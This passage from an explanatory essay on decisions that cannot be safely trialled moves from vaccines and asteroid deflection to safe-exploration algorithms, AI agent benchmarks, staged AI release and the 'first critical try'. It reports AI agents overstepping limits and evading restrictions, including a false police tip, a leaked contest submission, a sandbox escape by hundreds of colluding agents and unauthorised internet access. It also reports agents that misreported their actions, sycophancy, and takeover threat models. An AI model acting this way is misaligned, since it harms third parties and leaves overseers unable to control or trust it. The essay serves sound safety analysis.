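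Overlapping the phases cannot reveal a delayed harm sooner. The FDA required a median follow-up of at least two months after the final dose, because most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. This was a reasonable inference from earlier vaccines, but the trial could not confirm it. The trial was also too small to reveal very rare harms. About 21,700 people received the vaccine, so by the rule of three the trial could rule out only harms more common than about 1 in 7,200.

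In 2021 doctors found that vaccines of this type sometimes caused inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. American data from that June suggested about 1 case per 25,000 second doses among males aged 12 to 29. Even if everyone vaccinated in the trial had belonged to that group, the chance of seeing at least one case would have been only 58 percent. A traditional phase 3 trial of the same size would probably have missed the risk too. Doctors detected it because health authorities monitored millions of people after the vaccine's release.

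### A rehearsal on a harmless asteroid

Some decisions that seem one-shot can be rehearsed safely. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, a space agency might have only one chance to deflect it. NASA's DART mission tested deflection on an asteroid that was no threat.

The target was Dimorphos, a body 151 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. It was a good choice because astronomers on Earth could measure a tiny change in its speed by timing its orbit. On September 26, 2022, a spacecraft weighing 580 kilograms hit Dimorphos at 6.1 kilometres per second. The impact shortened its orbit, which had taken just under 12 hours, by about 33 minutes. NASA had set the minimum change for success at 73 seconds.

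According to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026), the spacecraft deflected the asteroid more than models had predicted. The impact threw off debris, and the recoil added to the push from the spacecraft. Engineers planning a real deflection would need to know how large this effect is, because if they overestimated it, the asteroid might still hit the Earth.

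The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached the two asteroids in November 2026 to study the damage. ESA's *Hera’s asteroid shows its crater face* describes how the impact turned one whole side of Dimorphos into a flattened crater. Dimorphos is now tumbling, and Hera found hundreds of boulders moving around the pair. A future mission would have to consider such debris, particularly if a second spacecraft followed soon after the first.

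The rehearsal worked because an asteroid responds to an impact in the same way whether or not it is heading for the Earth. Geoengineers cannot rehearse on another planet with the same climate and people. One successful impact is also weaker evidence of how asteroids made of solid rock or metal, or much larger ones, would respond. A space agency with enough warning could therefore launch several spacecraft at intervals and use each later impact to correct the asteroid's course, so that success would not depend on a single attempt.

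### How strong the substitutes are

The table ranks each substitute by the evidence or protection it gave in its own case. A theory that had to predict rainfall, for example, would deserve much less confidence than the one about the atmosphere.

| Condition that fails | Case | Substitute | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small version contains the effect | Igniting the atmosphere | Theory | Strong, because pessimistic assumptions and independent arguments gave the same answer, though measurements came only after Trinity |
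| There is more than one system to test | Cooling the planet | Analogue (volcanoes), with models | Moderate for global cooling, weak for regional rainfall and decades of use |
| People can stop the trial | Gene drives | Containment and self-limiting designs | Strong while the containment holds, but weak evidence about a drive that spreads |
| People can stop the trial | Gene drives in Burkina Faso | Abstention | Strong against harm from a release if everyone abstains, but no help against malaria |
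| The harm appears during the trial | Nuclear waste | Analogue (old metal and ore) | Moderate if the conditions match, and no help against packing errors |
| The test shows normal behaviour | Volkswagen's diesel cars | Measurement in ordinary use | Strong unless the software can recognise the new test |
| There is time for a full trial | COVID-19 vaccines | Overlapping phases, then monitoring | Strong for common early harms, weak for late ones |
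| A failed attempt leaves another chance | Deflecting an asteroid | Rehearsal on a harmless target | Strong for similar asteroids, weaker for others |

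## AI agents that act in cautious steps

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own series of actions to carry out a task, such as adjusting a machine, running commands or filling in web forms. Like the builders of a dam, it often cannot test an action without really taking it, though it usually has less at stake and faces the problem many times a day. Researchers have designed algorithms that start with actions known to be safe and gradually try others, make sure the agent can return to a safe state, or defer to a person. Most current agents are language models that instead follow written rules, and they do so inconsistently.

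### Growing a safe region

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, is the algorithm closest to a staged rollout. It looks for the best setting of a system while trying only settings that it can show to be safe. As *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains, it needs at least one setting already known to be safe. It also needs a measurable safety value f(x) that must not fall below a threshold h, and a limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, on how quickly f can change between settings.

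The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. It measures the system at a safe setting and updates a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and error bounds for every setting.
2. It enlarges the safe set. If l(x) is the lowest plausible safety value at a safe setting x, a new setting x′ joins the set when l(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h.
3. Within the safe set, it considers the settings that might be the best and those that might allow the set to grow. It tries the one whose value is most uncertain.

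The search ends when the algorithm can add no more settings and has found the best of those it can reach.

Suppose an agent controls a chemical reactor that produces more at higher temperatures, and the pressure must stay below a limit. Let f be the gap between the pressure and the limit, so h is zero. Engineers believe the gap cannot change by more than 0.1 bar per degree. The sensor is accurate to within 1 bar, and 100°C is known to be safe.

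| Temperature tried | Measured gap (bar) | Smallest plausible gap (bar) | Highest temperature now known to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100°C | 5.0 | 4.0 | 140°C |
| 140°C | 3.0 | 2.0 | 160°C |
| 160°C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 170°C |
| 170°C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 175°C |

At 100°C the gap between the pressure and its limit is at least 4 bars and can shrink by at most 0.1 bar per degree, so the agent may raise the temperature by 40 degrees. Each later step is half as long as the one before, and the agent never passes 180°C. The pressure would reach its limit at 200°C. The unused 20 degrees are a safety margin against sensor error, and a sensor accurate to 0.2 bar would let the agent get to 196°C.

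This works only if the agent's measurements show danger approaching. Suppose that a second reaction starts at 150°C and raises the pressure by 12.5 bars within one degree. The agent measures a comfortable safety margin at 140°C, moves to 160°C as the table allows, and wrecks the reactor. If it had correctly assumed that pressure could rise by up to 12.5 bars per degree, it would have stopped in time, but its first step would have been a third of a degree, and it would have needed about 245 trials to reach 150°C. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that the worst-case rate of change is typically so large that the set of conditions known to be safe can hardly grow.

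Cautious steps also work only if the measurements can detect the danger. The drug fialuridine, which damaged patients' livers only after weeks of treatment, would have looked safe at every dose in a short trial, however carefully an algorithm had chosen the doses.

Some popular variants of SafeOpt drop the Lipschitz constant, which nobody knows, and rely on the statistical model's error bounds alone. If those bounds are too narrow, these variants will classify dangerous settings as safe. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that SafeOpt may never reach the best setting if it lies in a separate safe region, with dangerous settings in between. More recent work has mostly reduced the computing power the search needs. The method in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) does this, but it still starts from a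 known safe setting and assumes a limit on how fast the danger can grow.

### Keeping a return path

SafeOpt treats each trial as separate, but a robot's position depends on its earlier moves. A rover on Mars may drive safely down a slope that it cannot climb back up. Most learning algorithms of the time assumed that an agent could eventually get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored them. They restricted the agent to plans that would very probably leave it able to return, given its current beliefs about the terrain. In simulations that included Martian terrain, their method explored better than classical methods.

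*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined this idea with SafeOpt. Its agent enters a new state only if the state is safe and the agent can reach it safely and get back to the states it already considered safe.

A small chance of being stranded adds up over many trips. If each trip has an independent 99 percent chance of a safe return, the chance of returning safely from all 100 trips is about 37 percent. The guarantee also covers only what the designers include in the "state". For example, an agent can return to its starting screen after sending an email, even though the recipient still has the email.

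### Penalties for lost options

Some useful actions cannot be undone, so an agent that refuses all of them will often fail at its task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalizing the agent for the options it eliminates, using a method called relative reachability. At each step, the method compares the states the agent could still reach after an action with those it could have reached by doing nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability.

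Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room. The shortest route breaks a vase, and taking a detour loses 1 point. Half the states the robot could otherwise reach have an unbroken vase, so breaking it makes them unreachable. If the penalty is the fraction of states made unreachable multiplied by a weight of 4, breaking the vase loses 2 points, so the robot takes the detour and scores 9 instead of 8. The penalty can also count states that become slower to reach. If each step towards a state multiplies its reachability by 0.9, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.35.

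The method compares the present with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, because a comparison with the starting state would penalize the robot for changes that other people made. The robot would then have a reason to stop someone from eating her lunch.

Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a related method, attainable utility preservation. They give the agent auxiliary goals, which may be random, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power its task does not require. In one simulated world, a single random auxiliary goal prevented much of the damage the agent would otherwise have caused.

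In both methods, a sufficiently valuable task can still outweigh the penalty. If the robot lost 3 points for taking the detour instead of 1, it would break the vase. Designers also have to decide which options count, because deleting a temporary file may make as many states of a disk unreachable as deleting the only copy of a thesis. The agent is also penalized only for losses it can predict.

### Pessimism and a mentor

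An agent could also allow for the possibility that its picture of the world is wrong. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes an idealised agent that considers many possible models of the world. Starting with the most plausible, it selects models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, then judges each plan by the worst result that any of the selected models predicts.

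Suppose two models with probabilities of 60 and 35 percent both predict that a plan will earn 10 points, and a third, with a probability of 5 percent, predicts a loss of 1,000. If the level is set at 90 percent, the agent stops after the first two models and carries out the plan. If it is set at 99 percent, the agent includes the third model and rejects the plan. The designer has to choose the level without knowing how bad the models it leaves out might be, much as an engineer chooses a safety factor.

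A very pessimistic agent would never try anything, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand control to a mentor, such as a person, whenever the mentor seems likely to do better. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. In the long run, it also performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often.

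The proof assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, and no real computer could run the agent in full. The mentor also has to know what to do. For a decision that nobody has made before, the agent could only wait for the mentor to make it.

### Rules in words

These algorithms are hard to apply to an agent that works through a computer's commands and web pages. SafeOpt needs a measure of distance between actions so that it can use one safe action to judge whether nearby actions are safe. But a command that deletes one folder can differ by only a few characters from one that deletes the whole disk. Developers of language models have therefore written down how they want agents to behave, and they train the agents to follow that text.

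Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude AI models in January 2026. The constitution says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, and asks Claude to reduce the delay, for example by making its choices clear and reversible and continuing with other work. But it asks for special caution before a potentially destructive action, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude cannot complete a task as specified, Anthropic would much rather it report this than get around a safeguard.

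In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec for its models, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes two kinds of harmful mistake. An assistant may misunderstand the task, for instance by deleting every file when a user asks it to "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, it should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. An assistant may also understand the task but carry it out badly. It can reduce that harm by limiting side effects, staying within its bounds and expressing uncertainty.

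In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also asks agents to work out missing details for themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. These two demands conflict whenever a missing detail matters, and both companies rely on the model to identify when it does.

### Whether agents stop in time

An agent's mistakes are harder to correct than a chatbot's. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that a reader can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, while an agent's wrong action has already changed something. An early irreversible action can also rule out later corrections.

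A traveller might ask an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. A careful agent would check that the seat is available before cancelling. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often cancelled the flight first.

One test of whether AI agents hold back when they should uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other differs in a single detail, such as a missing instruction or two records that contradict each other, and there the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25 percent.

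The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 percent. On average, the models acted correctly in 81 percent of the tasks they should have completed, but held back in only 59 percent of the tasks they should not have completed. They did worst when sources conflicted and best when they lacked the tools for the job, presumably because a missing tool is easy to notice.

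The agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something than when it would only produce a wrong report. They held back in 58.5 percent of the first kind of task and 61.8 percent of the second. When the problem became visible only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had received the warning. Three models tried to transfer $5 million they should not have sent, and the simulated bank stopped them only because the account did not contain enough money.

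In 2.6 percent of the runs where they should have held back, agents took the action and then told the user they had declined. This was rare, but it is the worst outcome for a user who might still limit the damage, because she does not know about it.

Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, and another language model judged the replies. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. But general progress does not seem to be enough, since models that completed one task of a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back from the other. Recent generations of Claude and Gemini held back more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, later models became better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

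Another test used ambiguous requests that matched more than one record. According to *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), one model, Qwen3.5-27B, often went ahead with an irreversible cancellation in one version of the test. In 63 percent of those runs, its final message mentioned the other matching record, too late for the user to do anything about it. Reversibility may also affect behaviour. In another version of the test, four of 13 agents acted more often when the action was reversible, by 21 to 44 percentage points.

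Software outside the model can hold back an action even when the model does not. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), researchers falsely told agents that their work contained mistakes, and the agents often damaged the work by "correcting" it. The researchers tried a written rule that required new evidence before any deletion or rollback, and a software gate that blocked such actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time.

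| Safeguard | Over-correction rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Written rule | 13% |
| Gate in the software | 12% |

The written rule did almost as well as the gate, perhaps because it specified exactly what the agent had to find before acting. The result also complicates the advice to prefer reversible actions, because the harmful action was often the rollback itself.

### A false tip to the police

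Anthropic's own tests have shown how a general rule can fail. On July 18, 2026, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude filled in and submitted the form, writing that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

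According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out forms in general. Claude therefore had to judge whether submitting the tip form would be destructive, which is less obvious for a few lines of text than for deleting a disk.

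Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28. That was 72 days after Claude submitted it. The company informed the police nine days later, on October 7, and published its findings on October 9. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This kept the tip from harming the investigation, but Anthropic had not planned it.

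The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw or got around a restriction on access to data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It said that most of the cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, contrary to its constitution.

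A test of this kind on the live internet is a small real deployment, because the forms go to real recipients. The 72-day delay left almost no chance of detecting a problem in time to stop it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

An agent may also mistake real operation for a test and so see no reason to pause. In a September 2026 assessment of some more serious incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was operating on the real internet.

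### Teams that check less

Companies increasingly divide large tasks among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents often behaved less safely than a single agent using the same model, even though a team has more agents that could notice a problem.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to select at least 27 for treatment at $4,000 each. Each patient not selected cost $500, so the average was at least $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to choose which to give up.

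Srinivasan and colleagues had either a single agent write a whole program or a project manager divide the work among eight coding agents, and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

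Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Transcripts suggest that one reason is that agents in teams less often ran the finished program on real data, so they less often discovered that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it, and sometimes treated it as another agent's responsibility, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility in people. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference was 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

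That figure comes from a statistical adjustment, and some other difference between the runs could explain part of it. The explanation also worked less well for a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The gaps on that task ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. All five models were versions of Claude.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. A shared group chat helped only some of the models on the sepsis task. In the best remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work and made one agent responsible for the finished program's safety, with permission to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought every model back to about the safety of a single agent.

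### The cost of stopping

If an agent asks too often, it saves its user little work. Suppose a wrong action would do $1,000 of damage, asking takes $2 of a person's time, and the person recognises a wrong action with probability d. If the action has a chance q of being wrong, asking is worthwhile when

q × d × 1,000 > 2

If a person catches 80 percent of wrong actions, the agent should ask for approval whenever q, the probability that an action is wrong, is above 0.25 percent. But someone who receives a hundred requests a day may start approving them without reading. If she then catches only 10 percent of wrong actions, the threshold rises to 2 percent, and most of the questions are no longer worth her time. Asking about harmless actions therefore makes the important questions less useful too.

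Automatic checks can also stop an agent needlessly. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that examines an agent's commands before they run. It caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands but also stopped 10 percent of the valid ones. If 2 percent of an agent's commands were invalid, then in every 1,000 commands the program would stop about 19 of the 20 invalid ones and 98 valid ones, so about five of every six stops would be needless. Its simplest checks, such as whether a command's grammar is correct, caught half of all the errors and never stopped a valid command. It would make sense to run these on every command and the others only on commands that could do serious damage.

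If an agent must ask before taking irreversible actions, someone has to decide which actions those are. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which developers label each type of action in advance. They label uploading a file as always irreversible, so a person must approve it, and scrolling as never irreversible, so the agent may do it freely. Clicking a button could sort a table or send a false tip to the police, so another language model decides each time whether to ask for approval. This avoids relying on the agent's own judgement, but the second model could misjudge the same things.

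Developers could instead do something closer to SafeOpt, starting with a short list of actions they know how to undo, such as editing files whose earlier versions they have saved, and requiring approval for everything else. They would extend the list as they learned what else they could reliably undo. Such a list would have stopped the police tip even though Claude did not recognise the form as harmful. It would also make the agent ask before submitting every ordinary form its user wanted submitted.

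## Staged release of AI systems and the first critical try

A company that trains a new AI model has to decide who may use it, and what it may control, before anyone fully knows how it will behave. One answer is staged release, which goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

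OpenAI could not roll back any of these stages, because it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. It also could not control what other developers released, and in August 2019 two researchers from Brown University published their own replica of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Leading developers now usually keep their best models on computers they control, so they can monitor, restrict or withdraw them.

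### Research, internal use and release

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's development into three stages. The table follows the summary in a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). "Alignment" here means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and "classifiers" are programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

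| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees, for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External release | Individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. Before internal use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. The company also replays records of employees' past programming sessions to see how the new model would have acted. OpenAI regards the move to internal use as a major change in risk because the model can then reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. Before external release, OpenAI runs more tests and simulated attacks, and outside experts test the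 most capable models.

OpenAI's own staff run most of these gates, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. A company that judges its own product while competitors are catching up has a reason to be lenient. But OpenAI has shown that it can stop work, which the Bureau of Reclamation had never done with a dam under construction. On September 20, 2026, a model in training gained limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

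It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects internet access. In September, most of the delay came after a person had started to investigate, so the automatic stop probably matters more than the 35-second limit.

A gate before release does not protect against harm in the earlier stages. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company during training or internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved, so it might never have gone through a release gate.

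In September OpenAI proposed an earlier gate. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any training run of this kind on a frontier model. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI considers full safety cases a distant goal because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigor of the aviation and nuclear industries.

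Developers can also stage a release by type of user. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has similar programmes for vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. Splitting access this way reduces the chance that a criminal gets the riskiest abilities, but it offers much less protection if the model itself is misaligned, because both groups use the same underlying model.

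### An update that users preferred

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. But the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, even when they described bad ideas or impulsive plans. On April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

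OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its metrics looked good. OpenAI had also started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which can favour agreeable answers.

A larger trial would probably have led OpenAI to the same wrong conclusion with more confidence, because flattery improved the ratings the company was watching. The trial had enough users but almost no chance of detecting the problem. OpenAI later promised to block releases over such problems even when other measurements were good.

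### A model that kept trying

OpenAI had more success with a later model that it had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, before OpenAI gave some employees access to it in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed.

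In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit results publicly. The model spent an hour looking for a way around the restriction on outside access, found one, and published its method. Earlier models had stopped trying when they met this kind of restriction, so it had looked stronger than it was.

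OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record entries cited the method, including one from another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did no apparent harm and even helped the contestants. If it had contained something dangerous, closing the page would not have undone the leak, just as AOL did not undo the release of its search records by removing them.

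In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. OpenAI observed that each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.

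OpenAI then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it could on a machine, but did no damage because the command timed out. After these tests OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The replays are good evidence about failures like those in the first trial, but weaker evidence about what an even more persistent model might do.

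### Doctors who gradually step back

A staged rollout can also expand what an AI may do without supervision. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should be minor and easy to correct.

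Suppose the AI makes a harmful choice for one patient in 200. There is a 39 percent chance that the first 100 patients include such a case, and a 92 percent chance that the first 500 do. The reviews would probably reveal the problem, but quite possibly only after the AI had begun to prescribe without prior approval.

The weekly samples would reveal it much more slowly. If the AI treats 400 patients a week and a doctor checks 20 of them, each sample has about a 10 percent chance of including a harmful choice. Finding one would take about ten weeks on average, and by then about 20 patients would have received a harmful prescription. This may be acceptable for acne cream, but the same schedule would be a poor choice for drugs that can kill.

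### Shared checks at capability thresholds

Developers can also set gates based on a model's capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra, a model it was preparing, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The company paused part of the training of its latest model for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run.

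A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its competitors. On November 30 OpenAI therefore proposed that all leading developers accept shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model.

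*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by ai-today.org, notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass. OpenAI suggests measuring progress with several tests, including perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had ten equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a model could become much more persistent without predicting text any better, and persistence caused the trouble in OpenAI's internal trial.

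Agreement among developers may be hard to reach. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to pace its own technology, let alone get every leading developer to do so together.

### The first critical try

In all these cases people could correct a failure and try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this will not be possible with the first AI strong enough to take over the world. In their view, developers can safely study only weaker AIs, so the methods they develop must work the first time they are used on a strong enough one. If the methods fail, nobody will be left to improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach once it has left, and to computer security, where an attacker searches for the one case that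 the designers overlooked.

People often call this step the first critical try. It is the first time people depend on an AI's motives being right and cannot recover if those motives are wrong.

A small release would not help at this step. The staging formula assumes that a small first stage costs only a small part of L, the loss at full release. But an AI able to take over the world could do so from a single data centre, so even the smallest stage would cost the whole of L. Only earlier stages could reduce the expected loss. If they have a combined probability D of revealing the flaw, the expected loss is

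(1 − D)L

If each of five earlier gates has an independent 50 percent chance of catching a flaw, only 3 percent of the loss remains. But if one flaw in five appears only when the AI is strong enough to win, the gates never catch those flaws. About 22 percent of the loss then remains, and no number of extra gates could bring it below 20 percent.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) gives reasons why trial and correction might miss a flaw. Two well-known reasons are that an AI's abilities might increase suddenly and that the AI might behave well to deceive its developers. Wentworth thinks some less dramatic failures are more robust reasons.

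Correction can hide problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, and customers have the same trouble as before. Developers commonly train AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers. This removes some faults, but raters systematically overlook others, and the training favours answers with those faults.

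Developers may also not know what to look for. Someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage, find that it works perfectly, and share the plans without asking whether the design could be turned into a bomb. Another AI could suggest better questions, but people would need to be able to judge its advice. In Wentworth's example, one adviser tells a medieval lord that a strange powder will explode, and another tells him that it lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right, and mixing the powder to find out would be unwise.

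The last reason is that trial and error improves whatever people can measure, which may not be what they want. Wentworth borrows an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A campaigner can learn by experimenting how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob cannot learn from such experiments whether voting for her would help create the society he wants.

The GPT-4o update is a mild example of the last problem, since the ratings went up as the advice got worse. People outside the company noticed the flattery within days, and OpenAI corrected it. Organisations have always hidden problems from themselves, and Wentworth argues that they usually survived because it is hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century technology. The survival of earlier institutions is therefore weak evidence against his argument, which is mainly about powerful AI.

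### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, asks what the phrase means and whether such a try is inevitable. In one sense critical tries are common, but the lack of a second chance is frightening only if failure is reasonably likely. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water could not learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but this is little reason to worry because the water is almost certainly not poisoned.

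People also sometimes succeed at a difficult task the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in situations that are safer but similar enough to learn from. Apollo 10, for example, took its lander to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface two months before Apollo 11 landed. People would also learn a great deal from catching an AI in a failed attempt to seize power. Carlsmith therefore thinks the real worry is more specific than the slogan, namely that with AI, people may not learn enough from the safer situations.

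He connects the critical try to an AI having a decisive strategic advantage, which means roughly that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Before an AI has this advantage, people are safe partly because an attempt would fail, but afterwards their safety depends on the AI not wanting to try. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

| Kind | What it would take to disempower humanity | Can people keep AIs from having it? |
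|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without help from others | Perhaps, if the rest of the world stays powerful enough |
| Coordination | Several AIs agree to try together | Harder, because people will probably need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power at about the same time, without agreeing to | Harder still, because preventing communication is not enough |
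| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a long period, without agreeing to | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever having a unilateral advantage. This would make a serious failure recoverable, as the outlets did at Fontenelle Dam. Preventing such an advantage would require power to stay spread out and defences to keep improving. A sudden jump in one system's abilities could make this impossible.

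Carlsmith is less hopeful about coordination. If only a very capable AI can detect another one's attack, the AIs that protect people could act together to defeat those people. People could try to stop AIs from communicating privately, but the Hugging Face break-in shows how difficult this may be. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and people stopped them. This was a serious but non-critical failure of isolation, the kind Carlsmith hopes developers can learn from.

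AIs could also act at the same time without communicating. A war might give many of them an opening at once, or one AI's attempt might encourage others to join. Ordinary staged release could make this more likely, because it ends with many copies of the same model, which presumably share its flaws.

### Training again until the alarms stop

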